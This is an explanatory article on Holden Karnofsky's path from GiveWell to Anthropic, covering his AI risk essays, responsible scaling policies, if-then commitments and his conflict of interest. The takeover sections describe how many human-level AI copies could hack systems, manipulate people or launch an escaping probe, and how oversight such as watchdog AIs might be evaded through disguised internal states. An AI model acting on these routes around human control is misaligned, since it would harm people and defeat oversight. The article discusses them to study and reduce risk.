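# Holden Karnofsky's move to Anthropic and writing on AI risk

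## From charity evaluation to AI risk, 2007 to early 2023

Holden Karnofsky is an American AI safety researcher who spent sixteen years in philanthropy before turning to AI full time. After Harvard he worked at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, where he met Elie Hassenfeld. In 2007 the two quit to found GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar and relies heavily on evidence such as randomised trials. GiveWell later began a more speculative programme with Good Ventures, the foundation that gives away Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. The programme took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky led it, in later years as co-chief executive, and by August 2019 it had made about 650 grants totalling $857 million.

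From 2017 to 2021 he also sat on the board of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. In February 2023 he took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety, and in January 2025 he joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Much of the argument over his views has taken place on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI risk where many AI safety researchers post.

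In May 2012, Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that hoped to design "Friendly" goals for a future superhuman AI. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 leading experts had checked the design. He thought a "tool" AI, which lists options for a person as Google Maps does, would be much safer than an "agent" that acts by itself. By September 2016, he had come to see the risk as more important. He wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once assumed experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, but had since found that no field of experts on the question existed.

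### The "most important century"

Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority in 2016, and it organised its thinking around "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016) defined this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In July 2021 he began a series of essays for a general audience on his blog, Cold Takes, with *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*. He argued in the series that AI could make this the most important century in human history, for better or worse. Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, reposted the series on LessWrong with a note that it might be the most compelling case of its kind. One reader later wrote that the essays had helped turn them into an alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI pursue the aims its developers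 intend.

The argument starts from AI systems that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky (2021) described them in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* and named them PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". Such systems might fall short of general intelligence, and they might be many separate programs, with some writing papers, others designing manufacturing processes or looking for errors, and "manager" AIs handing out the work. Karnofsky expected companies to build these programs for commercial reasons until together they could do everything in research that had once required a person.

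This creates a feedback loop, which *The "most important century" blog post series* illustrates with food. Eight people have one idea each, and every idea raises the food supply by half. Food grows from 8 units to 205 (8 × 1.5⁸), which feeds 205 people, who then have 205 ideas. Karnofsky thought economies had worked roughly like this for most of history. The loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when rising wealth began to produce richer people rather than more people. AI that could do research would restart it, because wealth can buy more computers to run more copies of the AI, which would have more ideas.

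How soon might this happen? Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, drew on several methods.

| Method | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| "Biological anchors": when will someone be able to afford to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest human tasks? | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| "Semi-informative priors": how long and how hard have people tried so far? | 8% | 13% | 20% |
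| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

The methods agree less than the bottom row may suggest. In the roadmap to the series, Karnofsky called biological anchors the main factor in his forecasts, and without it the case for an early date would have rested largely on the survey. The survey is weak support, because a minority of the researchers were asked a slightly different version of the question and gave much later dates. Karnofsky also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had written many of the underlying reports while he was its co-chief executive. Outside economists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers had reviewed most of the main reports.

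He expected many readers to wait for a mature field of experts to reach a consensus. He answered that the world might not have time, as with an early warning of a pandemic, and that publicity was the best way to draw out any fatal objection. He added that a person who always waits for consensus can never be early to anything important.

### Why the present looked unusual

Karnofsky argued that the present is already strange, so a world-changing event within a few decades is less far-fetched than it sounds. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone can remember, but that pace is only about two centuries old. Inventions are also concentrated in recent centuries. Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery begins four million years ago, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the period after 1500. Karnofsky admitted that reference books may favour the recent past.

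In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky worked out what would happen if today's growth continued. At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. By his high-end estimate, the Milky Way contains 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, and nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time without travelling far faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

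Yet 8,200 years is less time than farming civilisation has already lasted. So growth will have to slow down, end in a catastrophe, or speed up and reach the limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach them in about 250 years. No more than about 80 centuries can have growth as fast as this one's, barring long slumps in between.

Some readers objected that value can rise without using more material, because people might invent ever better experiences with the same atoms. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky considered an extreme case in which a single blissful second is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (The essay overstates the number of seconds in a year tenfold, but correcting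 this moves the date by little more than a century.) For growth to continue after that, life would have to keep getting better at the same rate. He granted that this was possible in theory but saw no positive reason to expect it.

The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that growth at this rate must end within about ten thousand years. It gives no reason to expect anything dramatic before 2100, though it does make the forecasts harder to dismiss on the ground that nothing so strange ever happens.

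### Bottlenecks

Karnofsky himself raised the more serious problem, which concerns the step from automated research to explosive growth. In *Weak point in "most important century"* he asked what would happen if AI could do 99% of the work of science but people still had to run the experiments or get them past regulators. The last 1% might then limit how fast science could advance. Even an AI that could do every task might have to wait for physical experiments to finish. The researchers in the survey may also have had in mind something slightly short of full automation, in which case their dates refer to a much less important event.

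He conceded nearly all of this, including that he had not shown how complete automation would come about. He replied that automation need not extend to the whole economy. AI that could keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, because those products supply the energy, materials and computing power to make more of them. This helps his case, but mines and chip factories are themselves slow physical operations of the kind the objection is about.

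### How AI could overpower people

Faster progress would be welcome if the AI behind it did what people wanted, but Karnofsky feared that AI could be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its developers did not intend. His fear came from the way developers train these systems. They reward good results rather than writing out the AI's reasoning, and the training process adjusts a vast set of numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers what aims the system has developed.

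Karnofsky gave the example of a system that earns a reward whenever it gains control of more electric power, since that often goes along with making money or advancing technology. It might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its developers might not notice the difference until it was very capable. Something like this happened to humans. Evolution selected them for passing on their genes, but many care more about status or enjoyment.

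Older accounts of an AI takeover, including the Singularity Institute's, relied on a machine vastly more intelligent than any person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argued that a large number of human-level AIs could be enough. Training a big model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI would already have the hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies for about a year. Each copy might be no better at planning or hacking than a skilled person. But if the copies shared an aim that conflicted with human control, people would face a hostile population the size of a large country, and that population could grow as it acquired more computers. Even without bodies, the copies could break into critical systems, design weapons, or manipulate people into acting for them.

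Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that businesses would find uses for hundreds of millions of new workers very quickly. No economy has ever done this, and a slower rollout would leave more time to notice trouble. The second is that the copies would cooperate. Karnofsky had considered a future in which AI systems with different goals fight one another and humans control some of them, though he thought this too could end very badly. Still, the argument shows that a takeover would not require superhuman genius.

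### "Success without dignity"

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published a LessWrong post announcing a "death with dignity" strategy. He thought humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI, and proposed that people measure the "dignity" of their work by how much it improved the odds of survival, however low.

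Karnofsky replied in 2023 with *Success without dignity*. He imagined a world with very little dignity, in which the community working on the risk hardly grows and research brings no great surprises. He thought humanity would still have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover, which he put at something like "more than 10%" in a footnote. He described the post as a sketch of how things could work, and said that he and others could easily name ways for it to fail.

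His route to safety begins with AI of roughly human ability. Developers train it first to predict enormous amounts of human-made text and other data, then by reinforcement learning, in which people reward the behaviour they like. Karnofsky considered danger likely by default but saw ways it might not arise. Supervisors may be accurate enough that the AI is seldom rewarded for deceiving them. The model may also have learned the idea of "do what the supervisor is hoping for" from human text, so that a little reinforcement is enough to make it behave that way. It will have learned the idea of fooling the supervisor too, but basic audits could make that hard to do. The risk also depends heavily on whether people approve each step of the AI's work or only the final outcome, because rewarding outcomes leaves more room for hidden trickery.

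The leading models of early 2023 were trained with very little reinforcement learning, which Karnofsky considered good news. He guessed that training would come to depend more on outcomes, and it has. Reinforcement learning on the results of long tasks is now a major part of training, so one of the lucky breaks in his story has become less likely.

He also listed measures that needed no breakthrough. Developers could train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, with people checking a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could search hard for inputs that make a model misbehave and train the misbehaviour away, which a company might do just to avoid lawsuits. Or they could train a model on its own internal states, for example by penalising signs of dishonesty. This might only teach the model to disguise those states, though Karnofsky thought an AI with only human-level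 ability might not be able to.

Even if all this works, someone else could still build a more powerful AI, or build one carelessly. Karnofsky called this the deployment problem. But by then, safe AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could do safety research and monitoring. They might find a cheap alignment method that also works on stronger systems, demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict standards, or become so good at repairing security flaws that people could contain even very capable AIs. The same AIs could also speed up dangerous research, but he thought safety work would not have to keep pace for long if it produced one decisive result early.

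Karnofsky answered three objections: AI may pass human level too quickly for anyone to use the safe version; even human-level ability may come with ambitious aims, as the researcher Nate Soares had argued to him at length; and attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned AIs could ruin everything. He rated each as less than 50% likely. If each were just under 50% likely and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only about one in eight, which is consistent with his modest claim of "more than 10%".

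Karnofsky thought that many ordinary things would help, including good relations with regulators, clear communication and knowledge of the latest AI. If only a miracle could save humanity, almost nothing would matter except buying time and backing brilliant researchers. He accepted that some useful steps might also make matters worse, and a footnote in the post gave working for an AI company as an example.

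The most substantial LessWrong comment on *Success without dignity* disputed the idea that luck might be enough. The commenter argued that people who introduce powerful technologies, such as social media companies and the food industry, have hardly ever shown much foresight about the effects. Humanity has never really controlled its technology, in the commenter's view, so a good future would require a radical improvement in coordination, which seemed far-fetched to expect from luck. The history is fair, but Karnofsky's post dealt only with avoiding an AI takeover, and a world could do that and still handle AI badly. The commenter agreed that the burden of proof lay with those who were certain of doom.

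Another reader pointed to how human intelligence has affected other species. Housecats have done well, rats have got by, farm animals live in misery, and some of humanity's closest relatives are extinct. The comparison is a warning about living beside a more capable species, but it applies less directly to Karnofsky's route, in which people shape the AI's aims before it surpasses them.

A third worry was that a single misaligned AI could launch a self-copying space probe and escape for good. Someone answered that a missile could catch the probe, and that an AI able to build and launch one unnoticed would already have defeated any monitoring. The exchange did little to settle whether being outnumbered would stop a misaligned AI, a question on which Karnofsky's deployment phase depends.

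The thread also included optimists who thought he had been too cautious. One argued that language models had turned out to learn human values easily, and that training a model on large, carefully chosen sets of examples could instil those values before it learned to deceive. The reply was that knowing what makes people happy is different from caring about it, that models learn ambition as well as kindness from human writing, and that the record of human autocrats gives little reason to trust even a humanlike mind with unchecked power.

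## Proposals for what AI companies should commit to, 2022 to 2024

The hopeful story in *Success without dignity* depends a good deal on how AI companies behave, and Karnofsky had started giving them advice a few months earlier. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), he compared the development of powerful AI to a race in which a single mine could kill all the runners. A company that rushes could cause a catastrophe, but slowing down may not prevent one if a less careful rival goes ahead.

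Karnofsky wanted careful companies to make their own AI safe, look for signs of danger and warn others, avoid starting races, and keep their most dangerous discoveries from spreading. A company that succeeded could then use its safe AI to protect the world from other people's AI, but only if it was among the leading developers. His advice to be cautious was therefore in tension with the need to stay ahead.

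In *What AI companies can do today to help* (February 2023), Karnofsky asked companies to immediately start doing alignment research, building strong security, supporting safety standards, and creating less of the hype that draws money and talent into the race. He also wanted them to prepare their investors, staff and boards for times when safety would reduce their profits. But he thought they had to stay commercially successful, because a company that fell far behind would lose its influence. He did not prioritize raising governments' awareness of AI, which surprised a LessWrong reader who thought governments should pay more attention. By October he was arguing that regulation would be necessary.

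In June 2023 he published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He preferred "playbook" to "plan" because, as in *Success without dignity*, he did not think the world was almost certain to fail by default. Progress in any of four areas would improve the odds:

- alignment research
- standards and monitoring, which means agreeing how to test AI for danger and what should happen when a test finds it
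- an AI lab that is both successful and careful
- information security, so that nobody can steal a dangerous model

Karnofsky thought people worried about AI gave too little attention to standards and security. The idea of a careful AI lab was highly controversial, and many of his readers assumed such a lab would do more harm than good. It would have to advance the technology to stay near the front of the field. One reader feared that every AI company would see itself as the careful one, and asked how a lab would know when to stop building and turn to safety.

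### How a responsible scaling policy works

During 2023, Karnofsky worked on the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. "Scaling" means making models more capable, usually by training them with more computing power. In an RSP, a company states which abilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop until the safeguards improve. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR credited much of the content to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

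The company starts by picking an ability that its current safeguards could not handle, such as coaching a terrorist through making a biological weapon. It designs tests that should give a warning before a model fully acquires that ability, and decides in advance which safeguards such a model would need. It repeats the tests as its models improve. If a test gives a warning before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training or releasing more capable models until they are. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the company was following its policy, and did not want the policy changed hastily or in secret.

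METR's second example was a model that could acquire money and computers, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Criminals could use it as an unusually flexible computer worm. Its developer would need very good security to stop anyone from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a model could cause human extinction, safeguards might require advances in basic science, and a company might commit to pausing indefinitely.

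Anthropic had adopted its own policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) covers catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to add much risk.

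ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security that would probably keep criminals and terrorists from stealing it and would make theft expensive even for governments. It also promised to release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get catastrophically dangerous help from it.

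Anthropic would test a model every three months, and also each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The company aimed for a sixfold safety margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but the next test would come by 396, well below 600. This works only if the tests measure the right abilities, and Anthropic acknowledged that the science of designing them was young.

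If a warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test had been oversensitive, Anthropic could design a better one and resume training. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model. When it announced the policy, the company said it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would compete to solve safety problems so that they could keep building.

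### "We're Not Ready"

Karnofsky published *We're Not Ready* on LessWrong in October 2023 because people kept asking whether he favoured a pause in AI development. He first disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He then wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%. If it came soon and on the current path, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90%. He thought even decades might not be enough to prepare. His ideal pause would be global and legally binding, and would cover larger models, better algorithms and the production of more chips for training. It would end only when scientists knew how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, and another pause might soon follow. He had not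 held this view a few years earlier, but researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and he found it hard to rule out that slightly more powerful ones would be dangerous.

Karnofsky doubted that campaigning would produce this pause. It might instead lead to a ban in some countries but not others, or to rules so loose that only the most conscientious developers obeyed them. A ban might also cover large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that AI would leap ahead as soon as the ban ended. He thought a moratorium passed into American law with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought one that rested on executive orders, which the next administration would probably overturn, would be bad, but he had little confidence in either judgement.

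Scaling policies did not require people to agree on how dangerous AI was. Some people found the risks far-fetched, some expected safety research to keep up, and some cared more about keeping the United States ahead. Karnofsky thought they could all accept that certain abilities would justify a pause. Companies could also try out tests and safeguards long before legislators agreed on any. He said explicitly that regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own rules.

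However, someone who accepts a condition because they expect it never to be met may not be willing to accept the consequences if it is. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was agreeing to prepare for a pause at all, and that people could revise the conditions afterwards. Those revisions could weaken the conditions as well as strengthen them.

He also posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. One reader thought surveys showed public support for a strict global pause, and that moral stigma could hold the industry back even without new laws. Another expected support to collapse if the pause covered hardware, because that might effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia. A third agreed so closely with the first half of *We're Not Ready* that they wondered how much Karnofsky's conflict of interest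 explained the second half. The conflict was serious, since scaling policies would let Anthropic keep building and the pause he described would not, though his political argument can be judged without reference to his motives.

### The debate on LessWrong

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, had made a bolder case two weeks earlier in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy, which is a much more concrete request than "pause".

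In Hubinger's story, companies adopt the policies voluntarily and governments then turn them into law. At first the policies rely on tests of a model's capabilities, which researchers can make reliable by training the model to perform as well as possible. At the time, nobody knew how to test what a powerful model would actually do with those capabilities, so the policies should openly leave that test unspecified until researchers understand a model's internal workings well enough to show that it is safe. If the research falls behind, companies have to stop scaling and put their resources into it.

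Hubinger expected companies to agree because they give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He also thought governments would find it easy to act once 80% of companies had committed to safety standards and the rest were pressing on without them. But companies may no longer be willing to give up those profits once they are close, so his plan depends on legislation. In early 2025 a commenter on the post saw no likely way to get reasonable policies from 80% of companies in time, or to get lasting regulation of American ones. Anthropic had still not set out its ASL-4 requirements. The commenter thought scaling policies might be pauses done right if international regulation backed them, but not if they were voluntary. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

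Other critics thought the framework itself was poor. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), the forum user simeon_c argued that it lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and made the danger look smaller than it was. simeon_c believed that a company could not rule out a 1% risk of extinction at ASL-3, and that "responsible" was therefore the wrong word. simeon_c wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and build on established methods instead.

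A related complaint was about how Anthropic measured risk. Anthropic compared the danger from a model with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. This comparison shows how much danger a model adds, but not whether the total is acceptable. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the think tank IAPS, recommended an absolute limit on risk instead.

Readers also argued about whether Anthropic had made clear when it would pause. Both sides had a point, because Anthropic had set a numerical threshold for a model's ability to copy itself but was still working out its tests for biological weapons with outside experts.

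Many critics worried most that governments would treat the policies as a reason not to regulate. One critic would have been more sympathetic if supporters had said openly that a moratorium or a licensing system would be great, and that scaling policies might help in the meantime. Hubinger said he agreed with that. METR edited its proposal on 26 October, a month after publishing it, to clarify that it did not intend such policies to replace regulation. Christiano took the same position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), though he believed that even early policies such as Anthropic's made a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind.

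Another objection was that a company pausing alone would still face the competitive pressure that drove it to scale. That pressure gives it a strong reason to avoid pausing and, if it does pause, to decide quickly that the danger has passed. Outside auditors could make such a decision harder to disguise, but they could not remove the pressure.

When *We're Not Ready* appeared, simeon_c welcomed its frankness and asked for a similar statement at the top of METR's proposal. But simeon_c objected to Karnofsky calling scaling policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who held different views, because the policies had met so much opposition. In simeon_c's view, they were at most a compromise with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. This seems right, because Karnofsky's case for a broad coalition was about winning over people who worried less than he did.

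### One commitment from start to finish

In April 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he was no longer much involved in grant-making. He planned to keep working on dangerous AI abilities, early warning signs and safeguards, as he had for the past year.

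In September 2024, Carnegie published Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the company "will delay AI deployment and/or development" if necessary to have the safeguards ready in time. A company can make the promise voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025.

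Karnofsky worked through one commitment in detail, triggered by a capability he called a "tripwire". In his example, an AI would reach the tripwire if it could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagined this person having a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise.

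The best way to find out whether a model can do this would be to let such people try, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to carry out harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Or they could have a human expert play the part of the AI, see where the advice helps most, and turn the conversations into quick automatic tests. Most tests in 2024 simply asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on those is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a good score does not prove that it would be. Karnofsky suggested that companies act when tests show a model nearing the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

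The company then needs two safeguards. It must make sure that even determined users cannot get the dangerous advice, including by "jailbreaking" (wording requests so that a model breaks its own rules). It must also protect the weights, because a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing. Specialists can test the defences by acting as attackers. If either safeguard is missing, the company should not release the model or even store it. In practice, keeping the promise to delay would probably mean pausing further development once the warning signs appeared, until the safeguards were ready.

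Existing policies came close to this example but differed in how firmly they bound the company. Karnofsky noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both tied dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and pauses. Google DeepMind also discussed pausing but left itself free to decide case by case which safeguards each capability would need.

Karnofsky thought that many of the tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two, and that no test could completely rule out a dangerous ability. If-then commitments also suited sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a later LessWrong post, imagined a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI ever showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned. It argued that companies should pause now because models had since done these things or come close. A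 minor incident in a laboratory could trigger a condition that vague. Still, people can get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write the conditions down early.

In December, Karnofsky proposed more tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). His six candidates covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and the automation of AI research.

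Karnofsky still regarded voluntary commitments as a first stage. He sketched a timeline in which companies would experiment for a year or two, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and governments might start writing regulations after about two years. He did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. In the long run, he thought, the framework would need regulation and probably international coordination.

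### The escape clause

Until such rules existed, a careful company might stop while a reckless one continued. METR and Karnofsky both proposed an escape clause that would let a company set aside its commitments if less careful rivals were pressing ahead. Anthropic's first policy also had an emergency exception. The differences among the three mattered in 2026, when readers argued over what these texts had promised.

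| Source | When the company may go ahead | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | It believes other developers' continued scaling poses unacceptably high risks, and it has exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Tell its staff, board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe; keep working for immediate limits on all developers; be accountable for the decision |
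| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, for example a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it will probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, where AI would help in the defence | Consult governments and make the case public as far as possible |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | A developer that is not keeping to the commitments is close to building more capable models | Nothing in his short version; he pointed to METR's more detailed wording |

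Under METR's wording, a company that carried on would have to admit publicly that its own AI now posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Under Karnofsky's short version, it could carry on without that admission, even if a rival was only close to taking the lead. He hoped this situation was not imminent, because a few developers interested in such commitments seemed likely to build the most capable models of the next generation.

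Anthropic had set a much higher bar, which an ordinary competitor with a better model would not have met. In a footnote, the company added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Someone who read only this policy could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would pause even if its commercial rivals did not. But the company had also said it would revise the policy as it learned, though it expected most changes to be small. Its board could approve changes after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company.

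AI companies release products early and then improve them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, which Carnegie published on 16 December 2024, Karnofsky argued that doing the same with risk management might be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough. This approach suits tests and safeguards, which nobody could expect to get right the first time. It is harder to apply to a promise to pause, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing out because the promise has become expensive.

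## The move to Anthropic and the case for working there, 2025

Karnofsky started at Anthropic in January 2025, a few weeks after Carnegie published his essay on risk management. He had spent less than a year at Carnegie. Anthropic was one of the companies he had been advising in his published writing, and it did not announce his hiring.

A LessWrong user commented that they hoped to interview Karnofsky about how he learns, and someone replied that he was busy settling into a new role at Anthropic. This surprised another reader, because Karnofsky's own website still placed him at Carnegie. Several users looked for evidence of the move. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Holden Karnofsky* page listed him as a former scholar. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page gave his new title and described him as working on the design of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling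 Policy. His LinkedIn profile dated the move to January. One user added that he had told people in several private chat groups a few weeks earlier.

The immediate reaction on the forum was a handful of short comments about whether the news was true and when it had happened. Nobody argued about whether the move was a good idea.

The news reached a wider public on 13 February, when Fortune published *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). The article reported that Karnofsky was a "member of technical staff" under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, which a company spokesperson confirmed. Anthropic, then valued at $60 billion, now had three close relatives in influential jobs: Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario (the chief executive) and Karnofsky. Karnofsky had once been Dario's roommate, and he and Daniela had lived with Dario while they were engaged.

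Almost everyone at Anthropic has the same job title, but Karnofsky described his own work there in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 and released in October. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and its largest donor is Open Philanthropy.) He advised the company on preparing for the risks of future AI, and much of this work was on the Responsible Scaling Policy, including what a next-generation version might look like. He also led its threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong with advanced AI and what protection each danger calls for. He helped plan security, which involved choosing how secure the company should be and by when, because stricter measures tend to slow staff down. He also hoped to persuade Anthropic to adopt a plan against people using AI to seize power.

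### The conflict of interest

Readers had questioned Karnofsky about his marriage well before he took the job. When he published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* in 2023, he disclosed the marriage and asked people not to infer his views on particular AI labs from it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked how much of Anthropic his wife and brother-in-law owned, and said the prospect of becoming a multibillionaire would certainly affect the reader's own opinions. Another thought he had brushed the problem aside in his disclosure.

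Karnofsky apologised for giving that impression. He had meant that people had more than once wrongly inferred from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on some issue or would recommend a certain job there. He edited the post to say that his wife held significant equity in Anthropic, and some in OpenAI, but would not say how much. The first reader objected that the amount mattered a great deal. Another billion dollars might not sway Karnofsky, who had already helped to direct far more than that, the reader argued, but tens of billions would bring real power even to someone who planned to give the money away. Anthropic's founders have since pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which limits the private gain but does not resolve the concern about power.

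The question came up again in April 2024, when Karnofsky announced his move to Carnegie. Adam Scholl, a forum user, found the conflict of interest more alarming in someone who hoped to influence national policy, and guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who stood to lose the most money from a pause in AI development. He asked whether Karnofsky had considered selling the equity. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to part with all of it. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial about a company while married to its president, with or without equity. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all.

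The point about marriage is weaker than it looks. Selling the shares would have removed a large financial reason for him to want Anthropic to succeed, even though it would not have made him impartial. His claim about the shares' value depends on what a scaling policy is compared with. Such a policy may cost Anthropic money compared with having no policy, but far less than a pause would.

By 2025 the conflict had become one of his reasons for taking the job. He told 80,000 Hours that a nonprofit's great advantage is its neutrality, but that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, so he would face many of the drawbacks of working at Anthropic even if he stayed away. This is a reasonable argument about appearances, but the new job also gave him more power over decisions that the conflict could affect. In his reply to Scholl, he had pointed out that at Carnegie he would have little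 authority over anything besides his own time and arguments, whereas at Anthropic he was helping to write the rules on when the company would have to stop.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated the family's stake at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. That may have been too low, since each 1% of a $60 billion company is worth $600 million. Karnofsky called the worry completely legitimate and said people should not simply trust him. He felt that he had never cared about money, but did not expect anyone to take his word for it. He added that everyone has some source of bias, such as ideology or personal history. That is true, but equity gives everyone at a company the same reason to want it to keep going, while their ideologies differ.

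### What a company at the frontier can do

Karnofsky argued that some ways of reducing AI risk are much more open to a company whose models are among the best or most popular, and he described three of them. He admired several outside organisations and did not think that everyone worried about AI should work at Anthropic.

The first is to develop safety measures that are easy enough for competitors to copy. Karnofsky most enjoyed taking a half-formed idea, finding the many ways it fails inside a real company, and fixing them until it places little burden on the company. He gave the example of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaking, which took a lot of work to get running and more to make practical. Another example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which spread throughout the industry. Some critics say it spread because it makes products more useful,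 which would make it poor evidence that companies copy measures for the sake of safety.

His model for this was Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners it funded had asked food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and many agreed quickly because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. Karnofsky thought this had done more good than the foundation's other programmes, although he estimated that companies had kept about 50% of their pledges, or perhaps more. It is an encouraging precedent for small improvements, but less so for expensive ones. The campaigners had also applied their pressure from outside the companies, while Karnofsky was working inside one.

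The second way is through competition over responsibility. If a reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit, other companies may try to earn one too, and may find safety measures Anthropic has not thought of. To keep this incentive strong, Karnofsky suggested that eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should join the most responsible company they can find, while the other one or two might do more good at a careless one. Wiblin doubted that reputation had much effect, since Elon Musk's company xAI was still hiring despite news coverage of its release of a model that began to identify as Hitler. Karnofsky accepted that some companies would always do less than others.

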